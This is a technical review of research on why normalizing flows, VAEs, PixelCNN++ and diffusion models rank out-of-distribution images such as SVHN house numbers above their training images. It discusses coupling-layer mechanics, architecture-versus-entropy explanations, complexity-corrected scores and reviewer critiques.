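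Natural outliers also differ from one another, so a change that helps a detector catch one kind can make it worse at catching another. Li and colleagues took the internal features of an image classifier trained on ImageNet and kept only the 32 main directions of variation among ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images. A detector based on distances in these directions became better at catching ImageNet-OOD images but significantly worse at catching images from two other collections, one of texture close-ups and one of plant and animal photographs.

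They found the same limitation in a classifier trained with explicit examples of outliers. The classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It put bottles and cans in the third class, as intended, but could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like the in-distribution classes than like cups or skyscrapers.

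## How the architecture of a normalizing flow decides what looks familiar

If a flow's design causes it to assign high densities to images of house numbers, we should be able to see how by looking inside the network, and to change the ranking by changing the design. Kirichenko and colleagues tried both with flows built from coupling layers.

### What a coupling layer computes

A coupling layer divides its input into a visible part, x_id, and a hidden part, x_change, according to a fixed pattern called a mask. It copies the visible part, then shifts and rescales the hidden part:

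y_id = x_id

y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) ⊙ exp(s(x_id))

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication value by value. A neural network, which Kirichenko and colleagues call the st-network, computes the shifts t and the log-scales s from the visible part alone. To run the layer backwards, we recompute s and t from the visible part, which the layer copied unchanged, then divide by exp(s) and subtract t. The st-network can be arbitrarily complex because it never has to be inverted.

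The volume term is also easy to compute. The layer multiplies each hidden value by exp(sᵢ) and each visible value by 1. Since the visible outputs do not depend on the hidden inputs, the matrix of partial derivatives is triangular, and its determinant is the product of these factors:

log |det ∂y/∂x| = Σᵢ s(x_id)ᵢ

A flow stacks many such layers and adds their sums together. The masks alternate, so every value is hidden in some layers and visible in others. Glow and RealNVP also contain other kinds of layer, but after training, the volume factors of those layers are the same for every image.

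Training raises the log-density, which includes the sum of the s values, so this term favors larger scales. But a large scale also magnifies what remains of the hidden value after the shift, and the density of Gaussian noise drops quickly for large values. A large scale therefore raises the log-density only where x_change + t is close to zero, so −t must predict the hidden value well.

For one layer followed directly by Gaussian noise, a hidden value x contributes

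s − ½ (x + t)² exp(2s) − ½ log 2π

to the log-density. This is the log-density of a Gaussian with mean −t and standard deviation exp(−s). In effect, the st-network makes a prediction, −t, and attaches a margin of error, exp(−s). If its errors are typically 10 grey levels and the margin matches them, a hidden value contributes about −3.7 nats. With errors and margins of 1 grey level, it contributes about −1.4 nats. Overconfidence is expensive: an error of 10 with a margin of 1 contributes −51 nats.

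The difference of 2.3 nats between the two well-matched cases applies to each hidden value. If half of an image's 3,072 colour values are hidden, it adds up to about 3,500 nats, more than the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs in the 2018 experiments. An image gets a high density whenever its visible pixels allow accurate and confident predictions of its hidden ones, and the formula has no term for what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had discussed this interpretation of coupling layers before.

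### Neighbouring pixels

RealNVP's first layers use a checkerboard mask, which hides every second pixel. Each hidden pixel away from the border has four visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a network can predict the hidden pixels quite well from their neighbours. The same method works for pictures of shirts, faces and house numbers.

Later layers use a different mask with much the same effect. A squeeze operation first splits the image into four smaller copies, each containing one pixel from every 2 × 2 block, and the mask hides two of them. Every hidden pixel was next to a visible one in the original image, so the st-network can still rely on neighbouring pixels.

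To test whether flows use this shortcut, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two coupling layers on FashionMNIST and plotted its shifts and scales. The st-networks predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although the training data contained no digits. The scales were largest in the background and in big patches of one colour, where the network only had to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black. The first coupling layers of a RealNVP trained on ImageNet did the same for celebrity faces. This would give simple images an advantage whatever the training set.

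The noise vectors show traces of the same behaviour. When a flow trained on images of clothes maps a digit to noise, the digit's edges remain recognisable in the output. Averaging the output over 40 draws of the small random noise added to the pixels makes the edges clearer. So each region of the noise vector corresponds to a region of the picture.

### Copies passed between layers

Hiding large blocks of the image leaves most hidden pixels without visible neighbours, but it does not fix the flow. Kirichenko and colleagues built a RealNVP with three coupling layers and horizontal masks, which hide the top or bottom half of the image in turn, and trained it on FashionMNIST. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second reconstructed the top half almost perfectly, and the third did the same for the bottom half. Both did so even for MNIST digits.

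A network trained on clothes can't work out the top of a 7 from the bottom half alone. But when the first layer changes the bottom half, it encodes information about the top half there, and the second layer uses this information to predict the top. Kirichenko and colleagues call this process coupling layer co-adaptation.

An image with only two values can show how this works. Suppose the top value a varies with a standard deviation of 1, while the bottom value b is background, stays within about 0.01 of zero, and is independent of a.

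- The first layer hides b and adds a to it, giving b′ = a + b.
- The second layer hides a and predicts that it equals b′. The error is only about 0.01, so the layer can multiply it by 100, which adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the log-density.
- The outputs are −100b and a + b, which both have a standard deviation of about 1, like the noise they should match.

The second layer's prediction is excellent for any a, familiar or not. However, the 4.6 nats come from b being predictable, and the first layer could have gained them directly by multiplying b by 100. If b varied as much as a, it could not carry a clean copy, and the flow would lose as much elsewhere as the second layer gained. A near-perfect reconstruction in a late layer therefore doesn't prove that the whole image has a high density. The image also needs predictable regions that can hold the copy, and a digit on a black background has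 many. Kirichenko and colleagues also note that large patches of one colour make it easy to encode and decode information.

They demonstrated co-adaptation only with horizontal masks, where it is easy to see. They hypothesize that it also operates under the standard masks, alongside the neighbouring-pixel shortcut.

### The same network with a different objective

The experiment on capacity used the same RealNVP architecture but trained it to maximize the average log-density of the training images minus that of a second dataset. Images from the second dataset counted only while their log-density was above a floor of −100,000 for colour images and −30,000 for greyscale ones. Without a floor, training could increase the objective indefinitely by lowering the log-density of those images.

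These flows separated every pair of datasets they were trained to separate, but did not separate CIFAR-10 from a third dataset. A flow trained to assign high density to CIFAR-10 and low density to CelebA still gave SVHN densities similar to CIFAR-10's. When SVHN replaced CelebA in training, CelebA received densities similar to CIFAR-10's. The same happened with the greyscale datasets. Each flow had learned what distinguishes its two training datasets, but not how to tell the first from other images in general.

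Kirichenko and colleagues take the successful separations as evidence that flows fail because of their biases rather than a lack of capacity. That seems right, but the experiment also limits their claim that the objective has little influence. The architecture stayed the same, and a new objective that included examples of outliers completely reversed the ranking. Such an objective can easily outweigh the architecture, so their claim can only apply to maximum likelihood on the training images alone.

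### The same objective with a different network

The reverse experiment keeps maximum likelihood and changes the network. Kirichenko and colleagues first compared masks in RealNVPs of the same size, with eight coupling layers and no squeeze operations. Besides the checkerboard and horizontal masks, they designed a cycle mask to make co-adaptation harder. It divides the image into quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant using only the previous quadrant. Information about a quadrant has to pass through the other three before a layer can use it to predict that quadrant.

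They also tried a bottleneck in the middle of the st-network, which compresses its internal signal to l numbers and then expands it again. With a small l, the network cannot copy its input to its output. They set l to 10, 50 and 100 on FashionMNIST, and to 30, 80 and 150 on CelebA.

| Network | Clothes (training) and digits | Faces (training) and house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | Digits higher | House numbers higher |
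| Horizontal mask | Digits higher on average, but a better ranking | House numbers higher on average, but a better ranking |
| Cycle mask | Clothes higher on average | Similar, with house numbers slightly higher |
| Bottleneck | Clothes higher, most clearly with l = 10 or 50 | House numbers slightly higher |

With the narrowest bottleneck, the st-networks could no longer predict the hidden pixels of a digit accurately, and in the middle layers their outputs for a digit began to resemble items of clothing. This is roughly what out-of-distribution detection requires, because predictions that work only for clothes will be inaccurate for other images.

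The mask comparison is the cleanest evidence in the paper because the data, the objective and the size of the network stay the same. Only the pixels available for each prediction change, yet the likelihood ranking of clothes and digits reverses. The bottleneck is harder to interpret because it also lowers the likelihood of the training data. Worse-fitting models sometimes detect out-of-distribution images better for other reasons, so the improvement may not come from a bias towards global structure. Neither change fixed the flow trained on faces. Kirichenko and colleagues offer these flows as a test of their explanation and say that the changes do not completely solve the problem.

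Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, studied the same failure in Glow. They attributed it partly to the design of convolutional networks and partly to low-level features, such as textures, that all kinds of natural images share. If both contribute, changing the network may not correct every ranking, which would fit the persistent misranking of faces and house numbers.

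The bias towards local detail is also useful. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the properties that let flows generate high-fidelity images can harm detection, so removing them may make the images worse.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020), Schirrmeister and colleagues argued that low-level features dominate the likelihood, with the difference between neighbouring pixel values as their main example. They relied mostly on Spearman's correlation, which compares only rankings. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that such a correlation can't show dominance, since x and exp(x) have a perfect one without either dominating the other. This is true, but a detector that applies a threshold to the likelihood also uses only the ranking. A feature that ranks images much as the likelihood does therefore matters for detection, whatever the size of its contribution to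 the likelihood.

### A flow before training

An architecture can also favour some images before training. *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) plots the densities from a RealNVP initialised with zeros, which already gave several other datasets higher densities than CelebA.

When s and t are zero, every coupling layer leaves its input unchanged, so the flow's density is a standard Gaussian evaluated at the original pixel values. Kumar and colleagues scaled those values to run from 0 to 1, so the darkest images get the highest likelihood. An image with every value at 0.25 has a log-likelihood 768 nats higher than one with every value at 0.75. If mid-grey were at zero instead, the untrained flow would assign higher likelihood to images with little contrast.

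This result reflects the model's starting point and the pixel scale. It doesn't explain the ranking after training, because training changes log-densities by thousands of nats, but it shows that a reversed ranking can occur without any training data.

As a remedy, *InFlow* adds a switch to the coupling layers. For each input, a separate statistical test compares the input's features with those of the training data. If the input fails the test, the switch multiplies s and t by zero, so the coupling layers leave the input unchanged and its density comes only from the untrained base distribution. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the AUROC was 100% against both SVHN and CelebA but only 55.6% against TinyImageNet. The test does the detecting and the flow only converts its result into a high or low number, although Kumar and colleagues describe the method as a better flow.

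### The same kind of flow with a different input

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a RealNVP by maximum likelihood on image features instead of pixels. To get the features, they passed CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN through EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and took the 1,792 numbers it computes to describe each picture.

The AUROC rose from 6.0% to 73.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 6.3% to 99.99% for CelebA against SVHN. The other four combinations were all at least 99.98%, including CIFAR-10 against CelebA, which had been close to chance on pixels. High dimensionality alone can't have caused the original failure, because the new inputs still have 1,792 dimensions, more than half of the 3,072 in an image.

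The flow on features differed in architecture as well as input. It used fully connected st-networks and split the list of numbers in half, since features have no neighbours to exploit. Some of the gain could therefore have come from the change in architecture. The classifier also discards much of the pixel detail, so extracting features isn't one of the invertible re-encodings discussed earlier. It is closer to merging dog breeds into "dog", with ImageNet's labels determining what gets merged.

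*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) takes the idea further by fitting a diffusion model to features from pretrained networks. With ImageNet as the training distribution, it reached an average AUROC of 96.35% when the features came from a transformer trained on labelled images and the diffusion model was also given class labels. The choice of features evidently matters a great deal, because the method did poorly on features from convolutional networks. This is somewhat at odds with the 2020 result, which used EfficientNet, a convolutional network.

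Training on features can also lose the information that distinguishes outliers. Diao, Dai and Seljak (2025), in *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps*, studied simulated maps of how matter in space slightly distorts the images of distant galaxies. The outliers were maps that included the effects of ordinary matter as well as dark matter. RealNVPs trained on about a hundred summary features did worse than continuous-time flows, which have no coupling layers and transform every pixel gradually. The physical difference between the two kinds of map is subtle, so compressing the maps risks losing it. Pixel-level normalizing flows also did worse than continuous-time flows, which Diao and colleagues say reduce the biases of the older architectures. But continuous-time flows have a different training loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

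### The reviewers' objections

All four NeurIPS reviewers of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper found its observations interesting in the end, but one initially thought that publishing it could set the field back. That reviewer mainly objected that the paper presented guesses as facts, starting with the statement that flows do not learn semantic content.

Samples from the flows are evidence that they learn more than the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A RealNVP trained on CelebA generates faces, and one trained on FashionMNIST generates clothes, whereas a model that had learned only that similarity would produce smooth textures. An appendix experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They took the noise vectors of various images, replaced the values for a 10 × 10 square in the middle with fresh noise, and ran a CelebA flow in reverse. The surroundings hardly changed,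 but a face appeared in the square, even when the image was a house number.

In the published version, Kirichenko and colleagues concede that flows often produce samples semantically similar to the training data, and add that nobody has thoroughly studied how flows do this or how far they rely on memorised images. Their claim is therefore about which properties determine the density, and samples can't refute it.

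The same reviewer suggested why a flow might learn what a face is and still assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces. The semantic content of an image may amount to 20 bits, while its pixel values take 20,000. Twenty bits is enough to change the odds by a factor of a million, but it is only a thousandth of the total. If the pixel part varied between images with a standard deviation of 1%, or 200 bits, a steady advantage of 20 bits would give an AUROC of only 53%. House numbers led by 3,300 bits in the 2018 experiments, so a 20-bit advantage for faces would have been negligible.

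These figures are rough guesses, but the argument is good, and it attributes part of the problem to the training objective rather than the architecture. Maximum likelihood counts every bit equally, so a model gains ten times as much from improving its prediction of pixel detail by 1% as from learning all the semantics. The same would be true of a network without coupling layers.

If the semantic signal is present but outweighed, a different score should recover it from the same trained model. One method the reviewer cited subtracts the log-likelihood of a second model trained to capture only local detail. Schirrmeister and colleagues found a simpler score within Glow. The model works in stages, called scales, and after each one except the last it sends half of the remaining values straight to the output. In a three-scale flow for small colour images, the last scale handles 768 of the 3,072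 values, and these have passed through the most layers. Using only the last scale's contribution to the log-likelihood gave significantly better detection than using the whole log-likelihood.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the flow has learned nothing specific to its training images. But it doesn't quite prove that the last scale is semantic, because those values also describe coarse layout and colour, in which house numbers differ from photographs of animals. A reviewer of Schirrmeister and colleagues' paper also noted that the analysis works only for models with several scales, and that combining it with a correction for general image statistics did not give the best results, although their reasoning suggests it should.

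Good detection under another score can also come from a component other than the flow. Kim and Yoon add noise to each test image before scoring it, with more noise for images that are less similar to the training data according to a pretrained network. This corrected the ranking across ten pairs of datasets, but it worked about equally well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The semantic judgement came entirely from the pretrained network, and the flow's score only reflected the amount of noise.

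The reviewer also objected that visualizations of a network's internals are not tests. Visible edges in the noise vector do not show that it contains only edges, since semantic information could be spread thinly across the whole vector. Averaging away the added pixel noise would also hide such information. Most of the striking plots show the first few layers or very small flows, while later layers of larger flows seem to combine more distant pixels. The reviewer compared this to classifiers, which can recognise objects even though their first layers detect edges.

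The reviewer proposed measuring how strongly each value of the noise vector responds to each pixel. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted this and found that most values depend only on neighbouring pixels, while some depend on distant ones. They also found that the layers contribute fairly evenly to the volume term on average, so the early layers do not dominate it. The reviewer called these plots a start on proper testing and raised the score, but did not withdraw the complaint that the hypotheses were untested. But the masks and bottlenecks do test the two mechanisms, because the hypotheses predicted which changes would help.

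A different reviewer was least impressed by the experiment with EfficientNet features. The features came from a network trained on labelled images, so they unsurprisingly carry semantic information, and the hard problem is to learn such features with few labels or none. Using them is therefore a bit of a cheat as a way to improve detection, but the experiment is more useful for explaining why flows fail, since it shows that maximum likelihood and coupling layers can produce a good detector when the input makes semantic differences large.

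The reviewers also doubted how well the results generalize. A VAE usually has a bottleneck but still assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs, so a bottleneck doesn't always fix the problem. The meta-review asked Kirichenko and colleagues to make clear in the title or abstract that they had studied a specific type of flow, and the final abstract says so. One reviewer wanted them to acknowledge that even in a simple Gaussian, a point can have high density without being typical. Kirichenko and colleagues added a paragraph acknowledging this, but they argue that typicality doesn't explain why flows give high densities to structured images in particular.

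### How much of the architecture claim survives

The mask experiment establishes that architecture influences which inputs get low densities, at least for clothes and digits. The proposed explanation also seems broadly right: a coupling layer raises the density when its predictions are accurate, and convolutional networks most easily learn to predict from nearby pixels, which works on nearly any picture.

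The claim that architecture matters more than the objective has weaker support. The two can't be compared on a common scale, and the experimental results are mixed. Changing the mask changed the ranking of clothes and digits but did not resolve the problem for faces and house numbers, whereas an objective that included outliers separated every pair it was trained on. If the 20-bit argument is right, maximum likelihood also pushes any model towards pixel detail. The safest claim is that, among models trained by maximum likelihood on the same images, the architecture can change how unfamiliar images are ranked.

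*Image Generation Models* (2026) says interest in flows declined around 2021 or 2022, when diffusion and transformer models overtook them, and credits the revival to TarFlow, the model in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*. TarFlow divides an image into patches and computes the scale and shift for each patch from the patches before it, reversing the order from one block to the next. It has no checkerboard mask, so the details of the two mechanisms may not apply, but the arithmetic still does, because a patch gets a high density when the model predicts it well from the patches before it.

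## Simple images and other model families: how far architecture explains the failures

If the same arithmetic applies to TarFlow, the masks in older flows may be only one instance of a wider problem. The rival explanation is that images of house numbers and digits are simple, and even a correct density can be higher for simpler inputs.

### A correct density with the wrong ranking

Suppose each training example has 3,072 independent values drawn from N(0, 1), and the model is exactly this distribution. Its log-density at x is −½‖x‖² plus a constant, so it depends only on the squared length of x, which averages 3,072 for training samples. OOD samples whose values have the same mean but half the standard deviation have an average squared length of 768, so their log-density is higher by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats on average.

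Log-densities have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats among the training samples and 10 among the other samples. The AUROC is therefore almost zero, even though the model is perfect and contains no neural network.

The failure disappears when the model is trained on the narrow distribution and tested on the wide one. A correct model of the narrow data has a log-density of −2‖x‖² plus a constant. On average, narrow samples lie 2 × 768 = 1,536 nats below its peak and wide samples lie 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 nats below, so the model correctly scores narrow samples 4,608 nats higher. SVHN and CIFAR-10 show the same asymmetry.

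Nalisnick and colleagues applied similar reasoning to real images. They approximated the log-density around the mean image by a quadratic. If two datasets have the same mean, the OOD set's average log-density then exceeds the training set's by about

½ tr[H (Σ_OOD − Σ_train)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at the mean, the Σs are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. In the Gaussian example, H is minus the identity matrix and each diagonal entry of the difference between the covariance matrices is −0.75, so the formula gives 1,152 nats again. House numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 photographs but less variance, so they get a higher average log-likelihood if the log-density curves downwards. Exchanging the two datasets reverses the sign of the result.

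Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the reversal would persist for any Glow with a constant volume term, whatever its parameters, as long as the logarithm of the noise density is concave. Their argument relies on a quadratic approximation that may be poor far from the mean image. The conclusion is also partly about architecture, because it holds only for a restricted family of models. The standard Glow, whose volume term varies between images, is outside that family but shows the same reversal.

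Wang and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to images, with one mean and one covariance matrix for all the colour values. Its AUROC against SVHN was 2% when trained on CIFAR-10, 3% on CelebA and 0% on TinyImageNet. This is evidence against blaming coupling layers, since a simple Gaussian has none and still shows the same reversal, more severely than many deep networks.

### Compressed size and the corrected score

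Variance is a crude measure of simplicity. A black-and-white chessboard has about as much variance as an image can have, yet it can be reproduced from a short description. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measured complexity by the size of an image file after lossless compression.

They began with a controlled test, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also describes. They averaged random noise over blocks of pixels and enlarged the result to the original size. Bigger blocks make a simpler picture, and the simpler pictures got higher likelihoods. Because the pictures differed only in block size, complexity must have been responsible.

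On real images, Serrà and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between likelihood and compressed size. They report that complexity accounts for most of the variance in the likelihoods, and that compressed size would detect OOD inputs about as well as the likelihood does.

A more recent experiment isolates complexity in photographs. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a continuous normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially damaged photographs of the same kind. In this kind of flow, a network gives every point a velocity, and an image follows these velocities until it becomes noise. With likelihood as the score, the AUROC was 19% for reduced contrast, 20% for Gaussian blur and 33% for fog, but nearly 100% for added Gaussian noise. Lowering a photograph's contrast, which is much like halving the standard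 deviation in the Gaussian example, usually raised its likelihood above that of an undamaged one. The model had never seen low-contrast copies of its training images, and lowering the contrast hardly changed what the pictures showed.

Serrà and colleagues proposed to correct for complexity with the score

S(x) = −ℓ(x) − L(x)

where ℓ(x) is the base-2 log-density per colour value and L(x) is the compressed size in bits per colour value. A high S marks an input as OOD. In effect, the compressor acts as a second density model and the score compares the two.

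For example, the 2018 Glow model averaged 3.46 bits per value on fresh CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers. Suppose that a compressor uses 6 bits per value for the photographs and 4 for the house numbers. Subtracting these from the model's averages gives scores of −2.54 and −1.61, so the detector correctly ranks the house numbers as less familiar. The correction works here because the compressor uses 2 fewer bits on the simpler images, while the model uses only 1.07 fewer. If the compressor's reduction were smaller than the model's, the detector would still rank the house numbers as more familiar.

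Correcting the likelihood with PNG as the compressor gives uneven results. For the continuous flow of Bomatter and colleagues, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 10.5% to 78.2%. But with CelebA as training data, it lowered the AUROC from 17.9% to 7.7% against SVHN and from 72.8% to 22.4% against CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon also used PNG and got 80.0% and 97.4% for CelebA against SVHN with their two flows, so the correction doesn't always fail with CelebA as training data. But when their Glow was trained on SVHN, the correction lowered its AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 99.2% to 52.7%, even though the likelihood had needed no correction.

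The score also relies on outliers being simpler than the training data. Wang and colleagues built a set of generated images in which the outliers were slightly more complex, and the correction failed completely with a pixel-by-pixel model.

### Splitting the gap into entropy and misfit

Entropy gives the data explanation a precise form. Let P be the training distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p the model. The average log-density of each distribution under the model is, as before, minus its entropy minus its KL divergence to the model. Subtracting Q's average from P's gives the identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use to explain the reversals:

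E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

A positive value means that the training distribution has the higher average log-density, as a detector needs. KL(P ‖ p) is small for a well-fitted model, and KL(Q ‖ p) is never negative. So if Q has at least as much entropy as P, its average log-density can exceed P's by at most KL(P ‖ p). For a well-fitted model to give Q a much higher average log-density than P, Q must have much less entropy than P.

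The Gaussian example confirms the arithmetic. Halving the standard deviation of 3,072 values lowers the entropy by 3,072 × ln 2, or 2,129 nats. KL(Q ‖ p) is 977 nats, and KL(P ‖ p) is zero because the model is exact, so the total is 977 − 2,129 = −1,152 nats. If the two distributions swap roles, the entropy difference favours the training data and KL(Q ‖ p) is 2,479 nats, for a total of 4,608 nats.

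The identity is exact whenever the terms are finite, but it doesn't give the size of KL(Q ‖ p) for a real model and OOD set. That term depends on the density the model gives to inputs outside its training data, which the training likelihood doesn't determine. Low entropy therefore makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. For example, the PixelCNN++ models that Zhang and colleagues trained with examples of digits ranked clothes above digits, although the entropies were the same as for the models that failed.

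Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also note that the identity doesn't directly apply to models that put all their probability on a lower-dimensional surface.

### Ten pairs of datasets

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation with Glow and Residual Flow on ten combinations of training and OOD data, from five pairs of datasets each used in both directions. Residual Flow has no coupling layers, since each of its layers adds a small, restricted change to the whole image at once. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood in per cent.

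| First set | Second set | Residual Flow trained on first | Residual Flow trained on second | Glow trained on first | Glow trained on second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 2.6 | 99.2 | 8.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 2.8 | 99.1 | 9.4 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9 | 1.6 | 99.9 | 12.9 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.9 | 88.0 | 99.97 | 73.6 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 63.5 | 74.1 | 51.4 |

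In the top three rows, both flows fail only when the OOD set is SVHN. Residual Flow does worse than Glow on SVHN, so removing the coupling layers did not help.

The fourth row fits less well. Kim and Yoon count FashionMNIST as having more entropy than MNIST, which should give the digits higher likelihood, but both flows usually give the clothes higher likelihood. KL(Q ‖ p) probably outweighs the entropy difference here. The 2020 flows, which used a different image format, ranked the pair the other way. The difference in entropy can't explain both rankings unless the format changed the entropies a great deal.

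Kim and Yoon also proved a bound on what noise does to the ranking. If Q′ is the OOD distribution after adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of d values, then

E_P[log p] − E_Q′[log p] ≥ (d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ p)

The last two terms add up to the model's average log-density on the kind of data it was trained on, which is easy to measure. For the 2018 Glow it was −3.464 bits per colour value. Gaussian noise has an entropy of 3.464 bits per value when its standard deviation is 2.67 grey levels, or 0.0104 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise added to the OOD images is any stronger, their average log-density must be lower than that of CIFAR-10 photographs. Kim and Yoon's own Glow reached an AUROC close to 100% at a noise standard deviation of about 0.01, so the bound seems to account for the restored ranking rather well.

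The guarantee accounts for the result, but it holds for any images, including CIFAR-10 photographs with the noise added. So although the experiment is good evidence that entropy has a powerful effect on the density, it would have come out much the same if the original reversal had some other cause.

In another experiment, Kim and Yoon used Gaussian noise as the OOD data and gradually increased its standard deviation. A Glow trained on SVHN began to detect the noise at lower standard deviations than models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, as expected for a model trained on low-entropy data. But a Glow trained on CelebA behaved much like the SVHN model, even though CelebA has about as much entropy as CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy differences alone cannot explain this result, and point to KL(Q ‖ p) as the other factor.

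### Regions with few dimensions

Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, but a detector usually has to judge a single image. Kamkari and colleagues proposed a measure for single inputs in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024). According to Bomatter and colleagues, the measure pairs the density with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the model's samples can vary near that input.

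A toy example in three dimensions shows why both density and dimension matter. One region has a density just under 1 and extends one unit in every direction, so its probability is also just under 1. Another has a density of 1,000 but extends one unit in one direction and only 0.01 in the other two, so its volume is 0.0001 and its probability is only 0.1. A density threshold would rank inputs in the second region as the most familiar. A detector that also estimates the dimension would pick up that the model rarely produces such inputs.

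This explanation is consistent with the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that house numbers fill a tiny volume. But like the entropy identity, it describes a reversed density without explaining why training produced one. Applying it to a flow also requires computing the full matrix of partial derivatives. Bomatter and colleagues say this computation is tractable for heavily constrained designs such as Glow but prohibitively slow for modern continuous flows.

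### Gaussians, autoencoders and pixel-by-pixel models

If coupling layers caused the failures, models without them should do better. The table gives the likelihood's AUROC, in per cent, for five such models. The first four rows are from Wang and colleagues and the last is from Bomatter and colleagues.

| Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CelebA against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CelebA against CIFAR-10 |
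|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 2 | 3 | 77 | 72 |
| VAE, 64 latent values | 9 | 26 | 64 | 88 |
| VAE, 512 latent values | 4 | 9 | 76 | 81 |
| PixelCNN++ | 16 | 15 | 88 | 82 |
| Continuous flow | 10.5 | 17.9 | 49.6 | 72.8 |

A VAE compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent values, before reconstructing it. All five models do far worse than chance at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution. Because the models work so differently, the cause is unlikely to be specific to coupling layers.

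In the third column, results for CIFAR-10 against CelebA range from chance to 88%, so the choice of model appears to matter more when neither dataset is much simpler than the other. Some of the spread may come from how each group prepared the images. Bomatter and colleagues cite work by Heng and colleagues on a different detector, which scored 99.9% on this pair when they enlarged the low-resolution images and 50.2% when they shrank the high-resolution ones. The detector had apparently picked up the blur that enlarging causes.

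Energy-based models are an exception. They learn a score for each input that determines the density only up to an unknown constant. Wang and colleagues report that high-capacity versions sometimes score house numbers as less familiar than CIFAR-10 images.

Wang and colleagues tested that idea with data whose density they knew approximately. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, drew 80,000 images from it, and trained an energy-based model and a PixelCNN++ on those images. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's latent values to zero, which tends to give an image a higher true density than an ordinary sample. Both new models also tended to assign the outliers higher densities. But the energy-based model's densities for the two groups overlapped much more than the true ones did, so it understated the gap between them.

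So an energy-based model may flag house numbers because of an error that happens to help the user. Wang and colleagues attribute the overlap to the model's inductive bias, which they think influences densities far from the training set more than the data does. They could not run the experiment in reverse because there is no reliable way to draw samples from such a model. Still, this result, which doesn't involve flows, is some of the better evidence for the general claim about inductive bias.

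### Diffusion models and their relatives

Diffusion models and continuous flows differ from RealNVP in their training loss as well as their architecture. Bomatter and colleagues trained their flow by flow matching, in which an image is mixed with noise in random proportions and the network learns to predict the difference between the two, using squared error as the loss. They computed likelihoods only after training, so the reversal does not need the exact maximum likelihood objective either. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms that a closely related kind of flow shows the same preference for simple images in held-out data, and cites earlier evidence of it in diffusion models.

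Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, a model that removes noise from a compressed version of an image, trained on ImageNet at a resolution of 256 × 256. To detect out-of-distribution images, they scored each image by the diffusion loss, which measures how badly the model removes noise and approximates a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The detector failed badly on Describable Textures, which contains close-ups of patterns such as stripes, but did fairly well on the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist.

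To see why, Li and colleagues added noise to texture images at three strengths and had the model remove it. The model often reconstructed the images accurately, though it had never trained on that collection. A repeating pattern helps a denoiser in the same way that visible neighbours help a coupling layer, because the rest of the image shows what a damaged part should look like. This explanation is plausible, and Li and colleagues also attribute the failure to inductive bias. But they did not compare architectures on the same data, and ImageNet photographs contain plenty of fur, fabric and brickwork from which the model could have learned about textures. The experiment shows that the failure extends to a modern transformer, but not which property of the transformer causes it.

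The input format makes a large difference for diffusion models too. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on the internal features of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and used it to compute log-likelihoods. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the model had an AUROC of 93.3% against SVHN, where the pixel models in the table score 16% or less. Its AUROC was 86.5% against CIFAR-100, whose images are as complex as those of CIFAR-10.

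Fitting a density to features did not guarantee good OOD detection. The table compares the diffusion model with two simpler densities that Järve and colleagues fitted to the same features. Each cell gives the average AUROC in per cent, first for OOD sets similar to the training data and then for less similar ones.

| Density model on the features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
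| Diffusion model | 87.3 / 91.7 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 52.2 / 63.8 |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2 / 75.4 | 70.5 / 67.2 | 70.9 / 77.2 |
| Kernel density estimate | 59.6 / 60.8 | 55.3 / 55.3 | 50.7 / 50.8 |

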